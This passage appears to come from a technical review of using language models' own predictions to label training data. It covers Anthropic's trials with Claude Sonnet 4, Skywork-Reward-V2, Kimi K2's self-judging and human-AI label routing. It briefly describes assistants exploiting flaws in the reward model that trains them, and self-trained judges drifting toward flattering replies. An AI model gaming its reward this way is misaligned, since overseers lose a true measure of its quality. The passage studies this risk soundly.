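| Choice and order of examples | Leaves it | Removes the part that varies | Removes a constant tilt | Removes a uniform tilt if the proportions are right |
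| Salient irrelevant feature | Leaves it | Leaves it if every prompt shows the feature | Leaves it | Leaves it |

None of the four repairs removes the bias from the professor's endorsement in the GSM8K test. The endorsement stays with the same solution when the order changes, and it appears in every version of the prompt. A blank input doesn't include the endorsement, so it can't reveal the bias. The labels are already balanced because the professor endorses each side equally often.

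Researchers can treat a known feature much like position. They can ask the question again with the professor endorsing the other answer, or without the endorsement, and see whether the prediction changes. This is harder with political leaning, which is part of the statement's meaning, and impossible with a feature nobody has noticed.

Canavan and colleagues tried more general solutions with limited success. Normalising activations within clusters, which was meant to reduce the effect of irrelevant features, made little difference in the professor test. Combining many probes avoided the influence of political leaning on LIAR but failed on the news comments. Combining training on easy, correctly labelled examples with methods that use no labels did not work reliably either.

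## Trials in production training

Anthropic has tried two ways of using a model's own predictions in its production training systems, both with Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. One trial blended prompted predictions with existing labels and gained almost nothing. The other replaced human labels entirely with the model's own, and the resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels.

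### The EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied the EM posterior method to chat comparisons about helpfulness. The method starts from the student's prompted prediction and updates it with the weak label. Their best configuration improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but other methods had done better on the small models.

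A gain of half a point is hard to confirm. If the evaluation measures accuracy on pairs of replies, and the models trained with and without the method disagree on 10% of them, the gain would be two standard errors from zero only with about 16,000 pairs. The half-point figure also comes from the best configuration, so it may overstate the gain on new data.

The researchers blame the prompted predictions. They asked the base model to choose between A and B with a single token, and its margins on production data were too weak to correct many labels. Bayes' rule shows how strong the margins need to be. If the supervisor picks reply A, the posterior log-odds for A are

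margin + log(r₁/r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are, as before, the chances that the supervisor picks A when A is better and when B is better. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time on both kinds of pair, the second term is 0.85, so the method overrides the label only if the student gives A a probability below 30%. With a supervisor that is right 90% of the time, the student would have to go below 10%. A student that gives A a probability of 43% overrides neither. Wen and colleagues do not report how accurate the labels in this trial were, but if they were better than those of the half-billion-parameter supervisor, the method needed stronger margins than before.

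Weak margins also make it harder to estimate the supervisor's reliability. If the prior is 0.5 on every pair, the supervisor should pick A with probability (r₁ + r₀)/2. If it picks A half the time, r₁ = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.1 fit perfectly, but so do r₁ = r₀ = 0.5, which would mean the supervisor is guessing at random. The method then has almost no basis for deciding which labels to trust.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, and that the method has no fundamental flaw. As of April 2026, they had not tried two obvious remedies. One is to let the model reason in writing before it chooses, since a single-token choice makes it compare two long replies without writing out any steps. The other is to score longer continuations, such as a full sentence stating which reply is better. The scores would then depend less on how the model uses the letters A and B, but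 the sentences would need similar lengths for a fair comparison.

The model's probabilities are harder to use when it reasons before answering. Once it has written an argument for A, it may give A a probability close to 1, even if a second attempt would have favoured B. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model compare replies against written principles. Its answers after reasoning were so confident that the researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In a blend with α = 0.5, a label limited to that range could override the supervisor only if the supervisor's probability was also between 40% and 60%. Sampling many arguments and counting how often each reply wins would give a more useful measure of confidence.

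Either remedy could also increase the margins without making them more accurate. For example, a model biased toward long replies may write reasons that favor them.

The result has other possible explanations. The production labels may have contained few errors that the student could correct, or the agents may have fitted the method too closely to the small models and public data they used to develop it. Wen and colleagues note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. A trial of one method on one model and one dataset cannot show which explanation is right.

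### A reward model trained on its own labels

An earlier trial supports the view that Claude Sonnet 4 had knowledge that its single-token answers did not show. In their 2025 work on Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues had the pretrained model label 5,000 comparisons for the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They then fine-tuned the same model on those labels to make a reward model, without using any human preference labels.

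The original ICM search for mutually predictable labels puts the labelled examples into one prompt, but a single production example can run to thousands of tokens, so the researchers used fine-tuning instead:

1. The pretrained model labels every comparison. Where labels contradict each other, the program keeps the most confident one and changes the others to match.
2. The program divides the comparisons into several groups.
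3. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels this one.
4. The model trains on the combined new labels, and the process repeats.

For comparison, the team trained a second reward model from the same pretrained model and the same data, but with production-grade human labels. On RewardBench, a benchmark of replies with known preferences, the self-labelled model averaged 0.79, and the human-labelled one did better. But the model trained on 5,000 of its own labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, self-labelling slightly beat even 5,000 human labels.

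The largest differences were on the benchmark's difficult chat and maths sections. Most of the reward models scored close to chance there, while Claude Sonnet 4 trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Repeated fine-tuning did get useful preference labels from the same pretrained model used in the failed EM trial, so a better way of asking for labels might have produced stronger margins in that trial. But on hard comparisons, where a blend would most need the student's predictions, even this more thorough method did much worse than training on human labels.

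### Comparing the two assistants

Wen and colleagues next used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant learns to write replies that score higher. Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes on a mix of maths, code and instruction-following tasks. Both assistants then answered the prompts from RewardBench, and the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, scored their replies.

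The two assistants had similar average scores. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. It also learned faster, at about 2.5 times the speed on the chat prompts. The researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality on maths and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

Using the Opus reward model as judge is fairer than scoring each assistant with its own reward model, because an assistant can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model used to train it. But the scores measure only the judge's preferences, which may resemble Sonnet's, for example in tone, because the two models come from the same company and probably learned from similar text. That similarity would favour the self-labelled assistant, particularly on chat and safety, where no answer key exists. If the judge was trained on human preferences, as production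 reward models usually are, it could instead favour the assistant trained on human labels.

Independent checks could help show whether the self-labelled assistant was really worse. Researchers could run the assistants' programs, mark their maths answers, and ask people to compare the chat replies without knowing which assistant wrote them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the models and the production data are private.

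The trial also tested only the two extremes, human labels (α = 0) and the student's own labels (α = 1). The split result suggests setting α by subject, with more weight on the student's labels for chat and safety and more on human labels for maths and code. However, if the gains on chat came from biases that the judge shares with the student, setting α this way would give the student's labels the most weight where their bias is hardest to detect.

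### Dividing the labelling between people and models

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues divided labels by subject. People labelled which replies were more helpful, and a language model labelled which were less harmful. They trained one preference model on both sets of labels. The labelling model was separate from the assistant being trained.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mixed the two sources more closely to train open reward models. They started with about 40 million comparisons from public datasets, whose labels were often unreliable. Over eight rounds, people carefully checked some of the labels, while a group of large language models labelled other comparisons using similar human-checked examples in the prompt. After each round, they trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human ones. The next round concentrated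 on comparisons similar to those the reward model had got wrong or predicted with low confidence.

The best reward model from this stage then helped to sort the tens of millions of remaining comparisons. A comparison kept its existing label if the reward model gave that label a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, the language models determined the label. These language models were not the student, but the reward model that chose which labels needed review came from earlier in the same training process. Since a probability of 0.51 was enough to keep a label, any bias that this reward model shared with the original labels could go unreviewed. A further filter reduced this risk by requiring agreement from another reward model, trained only on human-checked data.

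Liu and colleagues tested parts of the process separately in its first round. Filtering with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by just 0.1 points. Adding human-checked examples to their prompts gained another 0.9 points, and filtering by people gained 2.3 points over the starting model. Much of the human labels' value came from the help people received. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two replies raised the score by 0.4 points, while people who also had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. This help made the labels more accurate but less independent of the models' mistakes.

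The final experiment in this work is close to overriding on a large scale. The researchers took some of the 14 million comparisons that the filters had discarded, swapped the preferred and rejected replies, and added them back to the training data. The average score of their eight-billion-parameter model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping the replies apparently corrected many of the discarded labels, although the model also had more data to learn from.

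*Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a system in which one model is both labeller and student. The model first learns to judge replies by training on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it writes several replies to a prompt and compares them in pairs against written criteria. Because the judge is itself being trained, its preferences can change along with the replies, as with the moving targets in earlier experiments.

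The developers tried to keep those preferences accurate by continuing to train the judge on tasks with checkable answers. This gives the judge some outside evidence, but learning to recognise a correct proof may do little to fix a preference for flattering essays. In July 2025 the finished model ranked first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous replies. That ranking reflects all of the model's training, so it does not isolate the effect of self-judging.

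### Sending uncertain cases to people

A developer can also accept the model's label when the model is confident and ask a person otherwise. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where people and an AI system judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI system judged each sentence 50 times, searching the web and reasoning before each verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

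On 1,918 sentences, the AI system was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI system 60.5%. Using the human verdicts on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the web evidence that the AI system had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Showing people the AI system's reasoning and verdict as well made them more likely to repeat its mistakes.

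Jain and colleagues measured these gains against labels from high-quality human raters, which a production trial usually lacks. They chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences. They measured the labels' accuracy but did not train a student on them. Still, the experiment shows that confidence based on repeated reasoning can identify cases where people do better than the model, at least for facts that a web search can check.

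The approach worked less well in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, where Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested it with GPT-5-mini on a broader set of questions, covering facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. They set the thresholds on separate data and again did not train a student on the labels. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

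People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even picking the better answer every time would have given only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence did little to identify those questions, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On a subset where the model was least confident, people were 28.4% accurate and the model was 37.7% accurate, so sending all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.
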